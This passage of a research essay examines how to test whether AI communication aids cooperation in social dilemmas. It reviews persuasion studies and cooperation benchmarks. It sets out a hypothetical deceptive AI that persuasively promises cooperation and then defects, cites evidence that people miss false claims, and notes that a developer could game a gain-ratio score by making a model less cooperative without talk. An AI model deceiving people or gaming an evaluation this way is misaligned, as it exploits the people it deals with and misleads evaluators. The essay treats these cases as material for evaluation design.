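Hackenburg and colleagues show how good AI systems have become at changing people's minds. In 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems and humans tried to win support for British policy proposals or raise money for charity. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

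The charity experiment is closer to a social dilemma, because participants had to give up their own money to help others. Each could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. But the AI had no money to give or keep, and the researchers had told it to persuade people to donate, so the donations measure how well it persuaded people and not whether it would keep its side of a bargain.

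The results also give a reason to worry about honesty. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly failed to notice false claims, as the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

This advantage may not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma. The AI seems to have been more persuasive largely because it supplied more facts, and there are few facts to supply about a game whose payoffs both players can see. In Diplomacy, Cicero was only about half as good as people at persuading people, though it is a much older system. The effects on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after talking to the AI to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this matters less in a dilemma where a person chooses minutes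 after the conversation.

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0) shows how persuasion can distort the gain ratio. An honest AI promises to cooperate and always does, while a deceptive AI makes the same promise more persuasively but always defects. The cooperation rates are again invented.

| | People cooperate | Person earns | AI earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
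| **Honest AI, no talk** | 45% | 33.9 | 13.5 | 47.4 |
| **Honest AI, talk** | 75% | 31.8 | 22.5 | 54.3 |
| **Deceptive AI, no talk** | 45% | 9.4 | 26.0 | 35.4 |
| **Deceptive AI, talk** | 90% | 1.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |

If talk between people adds 30 points, the gain ratio is 1.0 for the honest AI and 1.5 for the deceptive one. Using the two players' combined earnings does not fully solve the problem, because they rise slightly with the deceptive AI too. The person's earnings alone are no better as a test. They fall even when the AI is honest, because people who cooperate with it give up the chance to exploit it.

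With the honest AI, the person earns 31.8 points, more than the 30 each player gets from mutual cooperation. The person earns almost nothing with the deceptive AI, which collects nearly all the points.

A test should also report how often the AI did what it said it would do. Success at reaching agreements doesn't show this, since Wang and colleagues' selfish agents reached many agreements and broke most of them. The test should report the number of promises too, because an AI can avoid breaking promises by making none.

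Dafoe and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They point out that to cooperate, an agent needs to send messages that others take as honest, and that the same skill is useful for coercion. But they suggest that cheap talk may favour cooperation on balance, because people can stop listening if it doesn't benefit them. This argument is weaker if people can't tell accurate claims from false ones, or if they meet the AI only once and learn too late that it lied.

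They argue more generally that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, whereas gains in cooperation add up. But gains in coercion cancel out only if both sides improve, so they won't if AI systems keep improving and people do not. In Hackenburg and colleagues' research, coaching made the debaters at most slightly more persuasive, and the people they were persuading received no training in how to resist.

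### What existing tests of cooperation measure

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo et al., 2021) introduced one of the first large tests of social behavior in AI. Agents learn a game by trial and error, then play it with new partners in about 85 scenarios that vary the partners and the social situation. The scenarios do not compare play with and without talk, and the partners are bots. Agapiou and colleagues (2022) say in *Melting Pot 2.0* that meeting unfamiliar partners serves to "simulate questions of human compatibility", which is a substitute for testing agents with people.

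*CoDreamer* (2024) describes adding communication to four Melting Pot games. Agents that could communicate performed better with less experience of the games. However, the researchers gave every agent the same reward, the sum of what all of them earned, so no agent could gain at another's expense. The experiment shows that communication helps a team with a shared goal, but it does not test a social dilemma.

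The 2024 Concordia contest ran this kind of test in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the contest, for which 25 teams submitted agents. The agents negotiated prices, decided whether to join a strike, and tried to form an alliance between two villages, among other tasks. They faced unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar partners. Their average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small 9-billion-parameter language model, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

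The best Concordia agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. This would be worrying if agents could raise their scores by persuading others to be exploited. The designers tried to prevent this by choosing situations in which an agent does well only by finding gains for everyone, and by scoring each agent on how many agents in the simulation cooperated. They did not compare agents that could talk with agents that could not, but this comparison would be easy to add to some scenarios. In one, agents alternate between discussing a prisoner's dilemma or similar game and choosing their moves, so researchers could skip the discussion.

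In GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), language models harvest a shared resource each month and try not to exhaust it. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of simulations. Piatti and colleagues also ran the simulation without communication between agents and concluded that communication was key to success. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each simulation has five agents, all copies of the same model. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can persuade copies of itself to limit their harvests.

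GovSim also has a version close to a fixed script, in which each agent reads in its instructions that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a certain amount. Comparing this version with free discussion could show how much of the benefit of talk comes from that information.

### When a smarter model starts from a lower baseline

Some tests without communication are also relevant because they show how much the baseline in a gain ratio can vary. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds without communicating. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other.

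Models trained to reason at length before answering generally contributed less than ordinary language models. On average, o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens and o1-preview 9.2, compared with 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. People gave 18.3 in an earlier experiment with a similar design. However, o3-mini contributed more when the researchers set it to reason harder. All these models are now old.

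If researchers added communication to this game and scored models only by how much their contributions rose, o1-mini would have a large advantage, because its contribution could rise by as much as 14.6 tokens and Llama's by only 1.3. A developer could also improve a model's score by making it less cooperative when it can't communicate.

The baseline also depends on settings outside the model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven language models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Cooperation fell most for some of the smaller models. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when it could see the last two rounds and in 21% when it could see the last 80. Removing the instruction to reason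 step by step often reduced the decline.

The agents could see only each other's moves, but the result matters for any test in which agents communicate, because a conversation adds to what the model reads before it chooses. If it reads a long exchange of accusations after a defection, it may become less forgiving for the same reason. Researchers who compare talking and silent agents should therefore keep the visible history of moves the same and check whether the length of the conversation affects the model's choices.

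Researchers who test models in realistic situations instead of these artificial games have to make sure that the situations are still dilemmas. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked online workers and GPT-3 to write everyday scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or another game. Only 34% of GPT-3's prisoner's dilemmas passed the workers' checks, and those checks missed up to 85% of faulty scenarios. If a scenario is not a dilemma, an AI that gets people to cooperate may only have pointed out that cooperating was already in their interest.

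The table summarizes whether each test varies talk and whether people play.

| Test | Does it compare talk with no talk? | Do people play? |
|---|---|---|
| **Melting Pot (Leibo and colleagues)** | No | No |
| ***CoDreamer*** | Yes, but without a dilemma | No |
| **Concordia contest (Smith and colleagues)** | No, talk is built in | No, people designed the agents |
| **GovSim (Piatti and colleagues)** | Yes | No |
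| **Public goods game (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues)** | No, there is no talk | Only as a comparison from an earlier study |
| **Games with varied memory (Liu and colleagues)** | No, there is no talk | No |
| **Written strategies (Willis and colleagues)** | No, there is no talk | No |
| **Written scenarios (Chan and colleagues)** | No, there is no conversation | No, people wrote and checked scenarios |

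A gain ratio can be calculated from Niszczota and colleagues' one-shot experiment, but not from any of these tests. The ratio would be close to 1, with a very wide margin of error.

### Does play between models predict play with people?

Simulations may not be a good substitute for experiments with people, although they are cheaper and faster. One reason is that copies of the same model have learned from the same data, so they may interpret a message in the same way and reach an understanding that a person would not share. Two copies of S# cooperated with each other more than S# cooperated with people, partly because people were less reliable.

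Simulations also leave out people's guilt and their dislike of breaking a promise. A language model may imitate these reactions, but not necessarily in the same circumstances or to the same degree. A simulation is more likely to capture the part of communication's effect that comes from coordination.

The most serious problem is that people treat machines differently. In a simulation full of agents that return cooperation, an agent that always keeps its word does very well. When Wang and colleagues paired such agents with students, the students broke two-thirds of their agreements. Someone choosing a model based on simulations alone could easily pick the one that people are most inclined to exploit.

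Success in one set of simulations may not transfer even to another set, and moving from artificial partners to human ones is a larger change. Several teams in the Concordia contest reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones.

Simulations could still be useful for ruling systems out. A model that regularly lies to other models to get them to cooperate is a poor candidate for negotiating with people, and finding this out takes little effort. If a model is honest and cooperative with copies of itself, that is much weaker evidence that it is a good candidate.

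Researchers could find out how well simulations predict human play by testing the same AI systems in simulations and with people, then comparing the results. If the true correlation between the two sets of results were 0.6, they would need about 20 systems for an 80% chance of detecting it. If 50 people played each system without talking and another 50 played while talking to it, the study would need 2,000 participants, plus a few hundred playing in human pairs for comparison. The Concordia contest already has a suitable format, in which a single agent joins a group of unfamiliar agents and has to work out how they behave. Researchers would only have to replace the unfamiliar agents with people.
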